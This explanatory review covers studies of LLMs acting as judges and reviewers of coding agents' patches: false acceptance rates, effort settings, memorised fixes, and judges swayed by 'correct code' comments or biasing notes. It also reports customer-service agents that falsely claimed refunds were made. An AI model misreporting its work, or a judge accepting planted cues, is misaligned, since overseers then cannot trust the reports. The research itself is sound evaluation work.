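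Each of the three models reviewed every patch once at three of the five effort levels (low, medium and high), for a total of 810 reviews. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as a control on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model uses to think, call tools and write its answer. The default is high for Sonnet 5.5 and medium for both Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest.

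Before the main Opus reviews began, the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan with a public registry, which prevented them from choosing hypotheses to fit the results. They also wrote a plan for Sonnet and Haiku, but they never filed it, and they replaced its hypotheses after seeing the data. Only the Opus part of the study is therefore preregistered, and the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

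### How many wrong patches got through

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
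| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The data clearly support the first preregistered hypothesis, that Opus would accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus reviewed the same patches at both levels, so only the 14 wrong patches on which its verdict changed are informative. It caught 13 of them only at high effort and 1 only at low effort. If effort made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of at least 13 to 1 in favour of high effort would happen about once in 1,100 studies.

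The second hypothesis was that medium effort would be nearly as good as high, accepting at most 15 percentage points more of the wrong patches. This held too, since the observed difference was 1.8 points and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 10.8. The third hypothesis, that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high, did not hold because it cost only about 20% less.

For the smaller models, medium effort was 39% to 51% cheaper than high effort, but the researchers could not show that it was nearly as accurate. Most of the improvement in overall accuracy came in the step from medium to high effort.

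Studies of judges in other fields also find that the value of extra effort depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used four times as much reasoning at its high setting but still agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 84%. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where models judged agents that operate a computer, a small model at high effort often did better than a larger one at low effort, and for less money. Haiku at high effort fits this pattern. It cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium and made only a few more errors, accepting two more wrong patches and rejecting two more correct ones. The sample is too small to show whether the two settings are equally accurate.

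At medium effort, Opus agreed with the labels on 69% of the patches, a kappa of about 0.42. Google's judge, which used the same corrected rubrics as the engineers who labelled the patches, reached a kappa of 0.57 on a sample with almost the same share of invalid patches. Opus had no such guidance, and being able to run code apparently didn't make up for that, although the models and patches also differed.

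In all nine settings, the share of wrong patches that Claude accepted was much larger than the share of correct patches it rejected. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found the same imbalance when 14 older models judged feedback on school students' programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Judges can also be too strict. In a study by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models that judged short functions without running them often rejected correct code, and asking them to explain their verdict and propose a fix made this worse. The prompt evidently affects the balance, and telling a reviewer to reject only for defects that matter probably makes it more likely to accept.

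At low effort, Opus skipped its thinking step in 18 reviews and accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, so skipping wasn't random, but Opus's low rate of false rejections at this setting is partly due to reviews where it hardly checked the patch.

### What a review gate would achieve

A team that uses an AI reviewer as a gate merges only the patches it accepts. The benefit depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. If w is that share, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, the share of accepted patches that are correct is:

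(1 − w)(1 − r) / [(1 − w)(1 − r) + w × a]

Shen and colleagues set w to 16.7%, the share of agents' passing Django patches that the strengthened tests reject. For 1,000 patches and Opus at medium effort, the result is:

| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 785 | 79 | 864 |
| Opus rejects | 48 | 88 | 136 |
| Total | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |

Without the gate, 83.3% of the patches are correct. Of the 864 that Opus accepts, 785 (90.9%) are correct. The figure would be 87.5% at low effort and 91.2% at high effort. The researchers call the improvement modest. The gate removes about half of the wrong patches, for around $95 per 1,000 reviews, but one in eleven accepted patches is still wrong. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only two-thirds of the accepted ones would be correct.

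About a third of the rejected patches in the table are correct. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on 2 rejections among 35 correct patches. The 95% confidence interval for the false rejection rate runs from about 2% to 19%, so the gate could reject 13 to 155 correct patches for every 1,000 patches reviewed.

The benefit of extra effort also looks smaller in a realistic stream of patches, where fewer are wrong. In the study, 61% of the patches were wrong, and moving Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch it caught. Moving it from medium to high cost $2.30. If 16.7% of the patches were wrong, those costs would rise to about $1.50 and $8.40. Even $8.40 may be worth paying if a wrong patch would take a developer an hour to find later.

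Adding a second reviewer helps less than the individual error rates suggest, because the two models tended to accept the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both accepted 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%), compared with the 24% expected if their mistakes were independent. Repeating a review may not help either. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed, although a sample of 20 can't rule out changes in up to about 16% of cases.

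### Whether the issue required what the tests checked

All these error rates rest on the assumption that a patch is wrong if it fails a strengthened test. Those tests come from the reference patch, and a reviewer who sees only the issue may have no way to know what the tests require.

A Django example from *SWE-ABS* shows a requirement that a reviewer could find. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which copies an existing record. The button appeared only for users who were allowed to change records. Because copying creates a new record, it should instead depend on permission to add records. In simplified form, the developers and an agent changed the condition as follows:

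```python
# Before
show_button = can_change

# Developers' patch
show_button = can_add

# Agent's patch
show_button = can_add and can_change
```

The agent's patch still hides the button from people who have permission to add records but not change them. The strengthened test checks this case, and a careful reader of the issue could think of it too. By contrast, the PostgreSQL request discussed earlier did not mention numeric passwords.

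To find out how common each situation was, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare the failing tests with the issues. Claude judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other 3 patches had no failing tests to compare, because they passed every test and were changed to wrong in the re-check.

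| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Opus accepts: low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| No failing test | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Opus at medium effort missed only one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. Six patches are too few to give a reliable rate, but Opus may have had good reason to accept most of the patches it was counted as missing.

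Leaving out the 32 disputed patches removes the support for both hypotheses about accuracy. Of the 23 wrong patches that remain, Opus still accepted fewer at high effort (8) than at low effort (13), but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.063, above the study's threshold of 0.025). The results also no longer show that medium effort is nearly as good as high, because the confidence interval now reaches 23.6 percentage points. The same is true of Sonnet and Haiku. Part of the reason is that 23 patches are too few for a precise comparison.

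The disputed patches could also count as correct. That changes the error rates for Opus considerably:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted (of 23) | 13 (57%) | 9 (39%) | 8 (35%) |
| Correct patches rejected (of 67) | 10 (15%) | 17 (25%) | 17 (25%) |

On this reading, Opus is no longer much too lenient. At medium effort it catches 4 more wrong patches than at low effort but also rejects 7 more correct ones, so a large part of the apparent improvement in detection is extra strictness.

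The gate's results would change too. Of the 1,000 incoming patches, 167 counted as wrong. About 97 of those would now count as correct, so 93% of the incoming patches would be good before any review. The gate would raise this to about 97%, but about 93 of the 136 patches it rejects would be good, so roughly two in three rejections would be mistakes.

The truth probably lies between the two readings. A patch can be wrong even if the issue never mentions the tested behaviour, because people who report a bug rarely list everything that should keep working. Claude Opus 5.5 alone made these judgements, after the researchers knew the overall results, and no person checked them. The researchers recommend that people repeat this step.

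### Whether the reviewers noticed the defect

A reviewer might reject a wrong patch for an irrelevant reason, or notice the defect and accept the patch anyway. To check for both, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare the written reviews with a description of what made each patch wrong. Of the 205 reviews that rejected wrong patches, 146 (71%) described the known defect, 23 described part of it, and 36 described something else.

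Some of the 36 may have pointed to other real faults. In a separate check of 27 rejections of wrong patches, the models judged that 24 reported a real defect relevant to the issue, including 5 that had counted as describing something else. In 216 of all 232 rejections, the reviewers gave evidence, either an input that triggered the problem or the result of a command they had run.

The acceptances are more surprising. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect in its comments and still let the patch through. For Opus, the 55 wrong patches divide as follows:

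| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, defect described | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Rejected, defect described only in part or not at all | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Accepted, defect described | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Accepted, defect described only in part or not at all | 26 | 14 | 11 |

At high effort, Opus described the defect in 36 of the 55 patches (65%) but rejected only 22 of those 36 because of it. In the other 14, it may have decided that the issue didn't require the behaviour in question, which would fit the comparison with the issues. It may also have misjudged how serious the defect was.

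A developer who reads the comments on accepted patches could therefore learn about many defects that a pass-or-fail verdict would not show. It isn't clear how much time this would take, because the researchers did not examine the comments on correct patches that the reviewers accepted. If Opus's comments on those patches contain just as many concerns, the useful warnings would be hard to pick out.

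Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 cases they pointed to a real defect that the developers' reference patch also has, and in 5 to a real defect outside the scope of the issue. Only one claimed defect definitely did not exist. Most of these rejections therefore count as false because the reference patch is the standard for correctness, even when it has a defect.

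### Memory of the developers' fix

Django's fixes are public, and the models may have seen them in training. The researchers tested only Opus for memory of the fixes. Remembering a fix was associated with worse reviewing, even though a reviewer could compare the patch with the fix it remembers.

They first measured how much Opus remembered by giving it the text of each issue, without any code, and asking it to write the official fix. They counted how many of the fix's changed lines it reproduced, leaving out lines that already appeared in the issue. Opus reproduced 67% of the remaining lines, including all of them for 38 of 67 issues. In a second run it reproduced 73.5%, and 9 issues moved between the fully and partly remembered groups, so one run is only a rough guide to what the model remembers about a particular issue.

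*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same problem in models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Human experts revealed each issue in SWE-bench Verified to the models piece by piece and checked their answers for details that had not yet been revealed. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%.

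Claude Opus 5.5 then flagged 107 of its 270 reviews as having relied on memory of the fix. It accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in those reviews and 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. The first memory test showed a similar pattern. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully reproduced, compared with 27% where it had reproduced only part of the fix.

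Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who recognises an issue may accept a patch because it resembles the remembered fix, without checking it against the issue and the code. Consistent with this, Opus relied on memory in 56% of its reviews of correct patches but only 29% of its reviews of wrong ones, presumably because correct patches more often look like the fix. A wrong patch that differs from the fix by a single missing call would also look right to such a reviewer.

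Other explanations are possible. The issues that Opus remembers may have defects that are harder to spot, or the agent that wrote the patch may also have remembered the fix, leaving only small mistakes for a reviewer to find. A better test would disguise the familiar code. Chen and colleagues do this by renaming a project's files and functions, changing their order and rewriting some of the code without altering what it does. When they disguised SWE-bench Verified's repositories this way, agents' success rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. If reviewers accepted fewer wrong patches in disguised repositories, that would be much stronger evidence that memory misleads them.

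Memory doesn't seem to explain the effect of effort. When the researchers removed every patch for which Opus had relied on memory in any review, 25 wrong patches and 7 correct ones remained, and the comparisons between effort levels still pointed in the same direction.

### One project and one family of models

All 90 patches are for Django, and all three reviewers are Claude 5.5 models given the same prompt. The issues date from before 2024, so the reviewers may remember the fixes. They would have no fixes to remember for a company's private code, so they could miss fewer wrong patches there, or more if remembering Django's code had helped them in other ways. More detailed instructions, such as a project's own review rules, might also change the results.

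A programming error left one kind of wrong patch out of the sample. The label check missed test failures that Django reports only in a final summary, so the researchers wrongly replaced three patches. All three models later reviewed these patches at every effort level and accepted them in all 27 reviews. One of the three was correct under the re-check's rules. Including them raises Opus's false acceptance rate at medium effort only from 47% to 49%, but the reviewers may be especially poor at finding this kind of fault.

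The researchers also relied heavily on the models they were testing. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the reviews, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, which the researchers then reviewed. They have published the verdicts and labels, so others can recalculate the error rates. Checking what the reviewers noticed is harder because the full transcripts are available only on request.

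## Three judges and the patches of 35 coding agents

Anyone who measures a judge's error rates on one agent and then uses the judge on a newer one assumes that the rates stay the same. A September 2026 study tested this assumption with three judges and about 8,700 patches by 35 agents. The judges accepted faulty patches from strong agents much more often than from weak ones.

In this study, a patch counts as correct if it passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and as faulty if it failed them. A false acceptance therefore means that a judge accepted a patch that failed the tests, whereas the wrong patches in the Claude study had passed them. The researcher has prepared 489 of the patches for two people to review, but neither has returned any verdicts yet.

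### What the judges saw and how often they were wrong

All 35 agents use mini-SWE-agent, the general-purpose program from the LLVM study, with different models, settings or versions of the program. They attempted 250 issues, a random half of SWE-bench Verified, and resolved between 20% and 78% of them.

The judges were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol. Each received the project's name, the issue and the patch, but could not run code or open other files. The prompt told them to accept a patch if it fixed the problem as the maintainers would expect, would pass the tests for the issue and left existing features working. An outage stopped a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, after about 87% of the patches, so the main results exclude it.

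| | Failing patches accepted (median agent) | Range across the 35 agents | Passing patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5% to 95% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5% to 90% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2% to 69% | 22% |

GPT-6 Sol is stricter with both passing and failing patches, but better at telling them apart. Its acceptance rate is about 38 percentage points higher for passing patches than for failing ones, compared with 25 points for Gemini and 21 for GPT-5 mini. When the researcher later resent some of the patches to the same judges, about one verdict in ten changed.

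GPT-6 Sol also helped design the study, analyse the data and draft the paper. The code and the individual verdicts are not public, so outsiders can't recalculate the results, although they can for the Claude reviewers.

These false acceptance rates are high for patches with faults that a test had already exposed. One reason is that a patch shows what the agent changed and not what it left out, as Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, point out. In one of their examples, the issue concerned Django's `isnull` filter, which finds records where a field is empty. The filter was supposed to accept only `True` or `False`, and the agent added a check along these lines:

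```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    # reject the value
```

The check is in the right place and looks complete, but it still lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

Omissions like this were the most common fault in Guo and colleagues' data, making up 76 of the 101 failures by an agent running on GPT-5.4. In a first set of Django patches, the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine that had omissions when given only the patch. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, caught only about a quarter of the faults.

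### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

Comparing agents by their false acceptance rates alone would be misleading, because strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, where the judges accepted failing patches more often. The false acceptance rate was 38 to 48 percentage points higher, depending on the judge, for an issue that no other agent had solved than for one that every other agent had solved. A strong agent would therefore have a higher rate even if the judge treated all failing patches for the same issue alike.

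The researcher removed this effect by comparing patches within each issue. Suppose a strong agent and four weaker ones all fail the same issue, and the judge accepts the strong agent's patch but only one of the other four. The strong agent's score for that issue is 100% minus 25%, or 75 percentage points. The agent's average score over all the issues it failed shows whether the judge accepts its wrong patches more often than other agents' wrong patches on the same issues.

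This average rises steeply with the agent's resolution rate. The rank correlation between the two (1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated) is 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. The average is 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the strong agents' passing patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling successes from failures for strong agents than for weak ones.

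Issue difficulty can't explain this pattern, and neither can empty patches, which every judge rejected. The mean correlation is still 0.78 without the empty patches. But the comparison doesn't show that greater ability causes the effect, because the agents also differ in other ways, such as code style. Another possible explanation is that more of the strong agents' failures are correct patches that over-strict tests rejected.

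The pattern found with mini-SWE-agent also appeared with another agent, OpenHands. In a follow-up, the same judges assessed patches from eight versions of OpenHands for the same issues, and the mean correlation was 0.94. This is useful confirmation, but eight versions are a small sample and the follow-up used no new issues.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same thing outside programming. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and judge all the others' answers. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of the much stronger Qwen3-32B's.

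Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. When they had another model look for obvious slips, it found fewer in the stronger models' answers. Similarly, a weak coding agent might edit the wrong file, while a strong one might write a tidy fix that misses one case, like the check for `True` and `False`. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the 35 agents' patches.

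### Showing the judge the agent's closing message

Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they did. The judges did not see these messages in the main experiment, but reviewers in practice often would, and a confident message might make a faulty patch look better.

The researcher tested this with 21 agents and 100 issues. Each judge assessed every patch three times, in random order: once with no message, once with the agent's closing message, and once with a message the same agent wrote for a different issue. The unrelated message served as a placebo, to check whether any extra text would change the verdict.

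| | Change in failing patches accepted when the judge sees the agent's own message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The placebo made no clear difference either, and each judge's acceptance of passing patches fell by less than half a point. With about 820 failing patches per judge, a large average effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one, or effects in opposite directions for different agents.

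In customer-service tasks, by contrast, confident language does seem to sway judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claimed to have issued a refund or changed a booking when the database showed that they had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated conversations 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. But deleting the closing message improved the judges' accuracy only slightly, so the message was not their only problem.

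The difference may arise because a patch contains the work itself, so a judge can check it and ignore the agent's description. In a customer-service conversation, the agent's claim may be the most visible sign that anything happened.

Showing the full record of the agent's work could also influence a judge more than adding a short message. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a model trained to predict whether an agent had succeeded relied heavily on the thoughts the agent wrote while working, and less on the final patch. It approved a faulty SymPy patch after focusing on the agent's thoughts.

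### Correcting a judge's results with its error rates

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of an agent's success rate if its error rates are known. Let T be the share of correct patches that the judge accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. The share of all patches that it accepts is then

judged rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

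true rate = (judged rate − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 75% of the answers are right, the two kinds of error cancel out. The judge's raw score is too high below 75% and too low above it. With GPT-6 Sol's median error rates, the errors would cancel out at about 64%, so its raw scores would make weak agents look better than they are and the strongest ones look worse.

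People often have to supply the labels for measuring T and F, so measuring them once and reusing them for every later agent would save work. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. The judges of the 35 agents don't meet that condition.

Suppose an old agent and a new one each attempt 100 issues. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both, but it accepts 50% of the old agent's faulty patches and 70% of the new agent's, because the new agent's faulty patches are more convincing.

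| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 50 | 60 |
| Correct patches accepted | 45 | 54 |
| Faulty patches accepted | 25 | 28 |
| All patches accepted | 70 | 82 |
| True rate estimated with the old agent's T and F | 50% | 80% |

For the old agent, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 50%, which is correct. For the new agent, it gives (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 80%, but only 60% of its patches are correct. The true improvement is therefore 10 points. The judge's raw scores show an improvement of 12 points, while the corrected scores show 30.

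The correction adds so much error because it magnifies any mismatch between the judge's rates on the old and new agents. At the old agent's rate, the judge would have accepted 20 of the new agent's 40 faulty patches, but it accepted 28. The correction divides those 8 extra points by T − F, which is 0.4, producing an error of 20 points.

The real data look much like this example. The researcher chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 and then with GPT-5.1, and compared the improvement according to each judge with the improvement according to the tests. Estimates from the raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 estimates less accurate. In about a third of the comparisons, the formula gave an impossible success rate, below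 0% or above 100%.

T − F was small for these judges, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied a mismatch by about three to five. Some of the increase in error comes from sampling error, which the formula also magnifies. But the correction made the average error 5.2 times as large in the real data, compared with only 1.7 times in simulations where the judge's error rates did not depend on the agent. The problem also varied by judge. For the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 assessed before the outage, its average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

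Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that sharing error rates between models can even reverse a comparison. In a test with biology questions, the corrected scores confidently favoured the less accurate model. One judge's T − F was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring T − F separately for each model and sharing the values only if they are similar. That check requires new labels for each model, so sharing avoids much less of the labelling work.

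The uncorrected scores also have a large average error, 3.8 points, given that half of the 20 version changes altered the resolution rate by less than 5 points. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a new version of mini-SWE-agent and a higher effort setting. Its test score fell by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. The judges were better at ranking all 35 agents, whose scores are much further apart.

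It is more reliable to check both versions' patches on a random sample of issues and use the judge only to make the estimate more precise. This avoids relying on error rates measured elsewhere, but these judges added little precision. With 80 issues checked by tests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions averaged 14.9 points wide. Adding the judges' verdicts on all 250 issues narrowed it only to 14.2 points.

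### When the judges and the tests disagree

All these error rates treat the tests as correct. To find out how often the tests might be at fault, the researcher asked another model, GPT-5.5, to decide whether 489 patches were correct. The model received the issue, the reference patch, the developers' tests and the agent's patch, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. The researcher instructed it to count a patch as correct if the patch would fail only because of an over-strict test.

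| | Patches sampled | Adjudicator disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, most judges rejected | 175 | 86 (49%) |
| Failed the tests, most judges accepted | 175 | 41 (23%) |
| Passed the tests, all judges accepted | 70 | 2 (3%) |
| Failed the tests, all judges rejected | 69 | 2 (3%) |

The sample deliberately contains many disagreements, with up to five of each kind from every agent, so these percentages can't be combined into an error rate for the tests.

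In the first row, the adjudicator agreed with the judges that about half of the patches were wrong even though they had passed the tests. If it was right, many of the judges' apparent false rejections were correct, and their real false rejection rates are lower than the 10% to 22% reported. In the second row, it agreed with the judges on nearly a quarter of the patches, about the same share that Faros AI's classifier had attributed to valid alternative designs on SWE-bench Pro. It attributed 18 of those 41 cases to over-strict tests.

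But mistakes in the tests explain only a small part of the judges' false acceptances. When the researcher used the adjudicator's verdicts to estimate how many labels were wrong, the average false acceptance rate fell from 59% to 57% for Gemini, from 61% to 57% for GPT-5 mini and from 37% to 34% for GPT-6 Sol.

The adjudicator's verdicts also provide a partial check on whether judges accept strong agents' failing patches more often because the tests are too strict. Among the failing patches that most judges had accepted, the adjudicator disputed the test result about equally often for strong and weak agents. After the adjustment for wrong labels, false acceptance still rose with the agent's resolution rate almost as clearly as before.

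These results depend on the adjudicator being right, and its agreement with the judges is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose all 175 passing patches in the first row were correct and the judges wrongly rejected them. An adjudicator that wrongly rejects 10% of correct patches, independently of the judges, would dispute about 18 of them. If it tends to make mistakes on the same patches as the judges, it could dispute far more. The 49% could therefore reflect wrong patches, shared mistakes or both. The low dispute rates where the judges and the tests agreed don't rule out shared mistakes, because an adjudicator that evaluates code the way the judges do would rarely dispute those results either.

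Language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers to 400 prompts. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. In a wider comparison, strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, make more similar errors. GPT-5.5 and two of the three judges come from OpenAI.

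The adjudicator saw the reference patch and the tests, which the judges did not. This should help it spot an omission, but it could also lead it to reject a sound patch for differing from the developers' fix, as Google's judge sometimes did. It could not run code to check its suspicions.

GPT-5.5 adjudicated the same 489 patches that are waiting for human review, so the two reviewers' verdicts could show how often it was right.

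## Whether judges repeat the errors of the tests

A judge is useful after testing only if it rejects some of the wrong patches that passed the tests. It may miss these patches if it receives the passing test results and relies on them, or if its developers trained it to agree with tests or chose it because it did. It may also miss a wrong patch if its own test has the same gap as the original tests.

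### Telling a judge that the tests passed

METR's maintainers knew that the patches had passed their tests, and an AI judge could easily be given the same information. To measure whether this knowledge makes the judge more lenient, researchers would need a set of patches that all passed, human verdicts on which ones were wrong, and a judge that saw the test results for a random half of them. No such experiment seems to exist for patches to real projects.

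Guo and colleagues compared reviewers with and without test results, but they labelled the patches using those same tests. Six models reviewed 122 patches by an agent running on GPT-5.4, of which 90 were faulty. In one version, the reviewer received an organised summary of the task and the changes, with unchecked warnings about possible gaps. In the other, it received the results of the benchmark's own tests.

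| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected, without → with test results | Acceptable patches rejected, without → with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit on what a weak reviewer could achieve with a perfect check. The prompt told reviewers to treat the test results as decisive and accept a passing patch unless they saw a concrete problem. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the tests on every patch. Reviewers that follow test results this closely would probably accept most wrong patches that pass, but the experiment can't confirm this because it counts every passing patch as correct.

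### Misleading comments and notes

Two studies of programming-contest problems tested whether judges trust a recommendation that says nothing about the code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 problems in each of five languages. They removed all comments and asked models whether each program was correct. Then they added a single comment at the top, "correct code", and asked again. The results for Python were:

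| Judge | Incorrect programs accepted, without → with the comment | Correct programs rejected, without → with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 15.3% → 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 20.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 35.8% → 17.2% |

In C++, Java and JavaScript, the comment also made all three judges accept 7 to 19 percentage points more of the incorrect programs. Comments suggesting that an expert had written the code had much less effect, at most about 4 points in these four languages. The judges were still susceptible to such cues when asked to write test cases before giving a verdict.

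The comment made the judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs, but hardly changed how well they told them apart. With the comment added, the gap between GPT-4o's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect Python programs fell from 48 to 43 percentage points, while Claude's rose from 45 to 48. If most incoming patches are correct, a shift like this could raise a judge's overall agreement with human reviewers while letting more wrong patches through.

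Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better answer in 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, covering code generation, code repair and test writing. They tested twelve kinds of bias without changing the code, mostly by adding notes to the prompt that favoured the first answer. The table shows how often two small models still chose the right repair when the note favoured the wrong one.

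| Note about the wrong answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 49.3% |
| It follows a standard expert handbook | 73.4% | 26.5% |
| It is a refined version | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| Its tone is confident | 73.8% | 12.7% |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 84.3% | 46.1% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scores below 50% accuracy even without a note because it tends to choose whichever answer comes first. The handbook note lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 3 points on easy repairs and 12 on hard ones, so the judge seems to rely on the note more when the code is difficult to assess. Qwen3-4B chose the wrong answer less often when told that most developers preferred that answer's style, so not every endorsement misled it. Qwen3-4B's figures are less certain because it apparently gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of the inputs.

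Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but they put the notes only on the right answer to save money. The handbook note raised the model's accuracy on repairs from 82.9% to 87.7%, so the note affected its choices. This test didn't measure how often a note on the wrong answer would mislead the model.

Several differences make it hard to apply these numbers to a judge that knows a patch has passed its tests:

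- None of the notes or comments mentioned tests. A real test result is evidence about the code, whereas "correct code" is only a claim by whoever wrote the comment.
- Zhao and colleagues' notes favoured one answer over another. A pass that every patch under review shares favours none of them.
- The programs were short answers to contest problems, and the judges were small or date from 2024.

Newer judges may also be less easily swayed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the study of 35 coding agents, the agents' closing messages had no clear effect on whether judges accepted faulty patches. Together, the studies make it plausible that telling judges the tests passed leads them to accept more faulty patches, but the studies can't establish how many more.

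### Training a judge on test results

Many judges of coding agents choose the best of several attempts at the same task. Researchers usually call these judges verifiers and often train them on past attempts labelled as successes or failures based on test results.

The `initials` function shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a judge on 100 patches. Fifty use `split()` and handle any spacing, 20 only shrink double spaces, and 30 don't stop the crash at all. The tests pass the first 70. The judge could learn either of these rules:

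| Rule | Agreement with the test labels | Wrong patches accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the code handles two spaces | 100% | 20 |
| Accept if the code handles any number of spaces | 80% | 0 |

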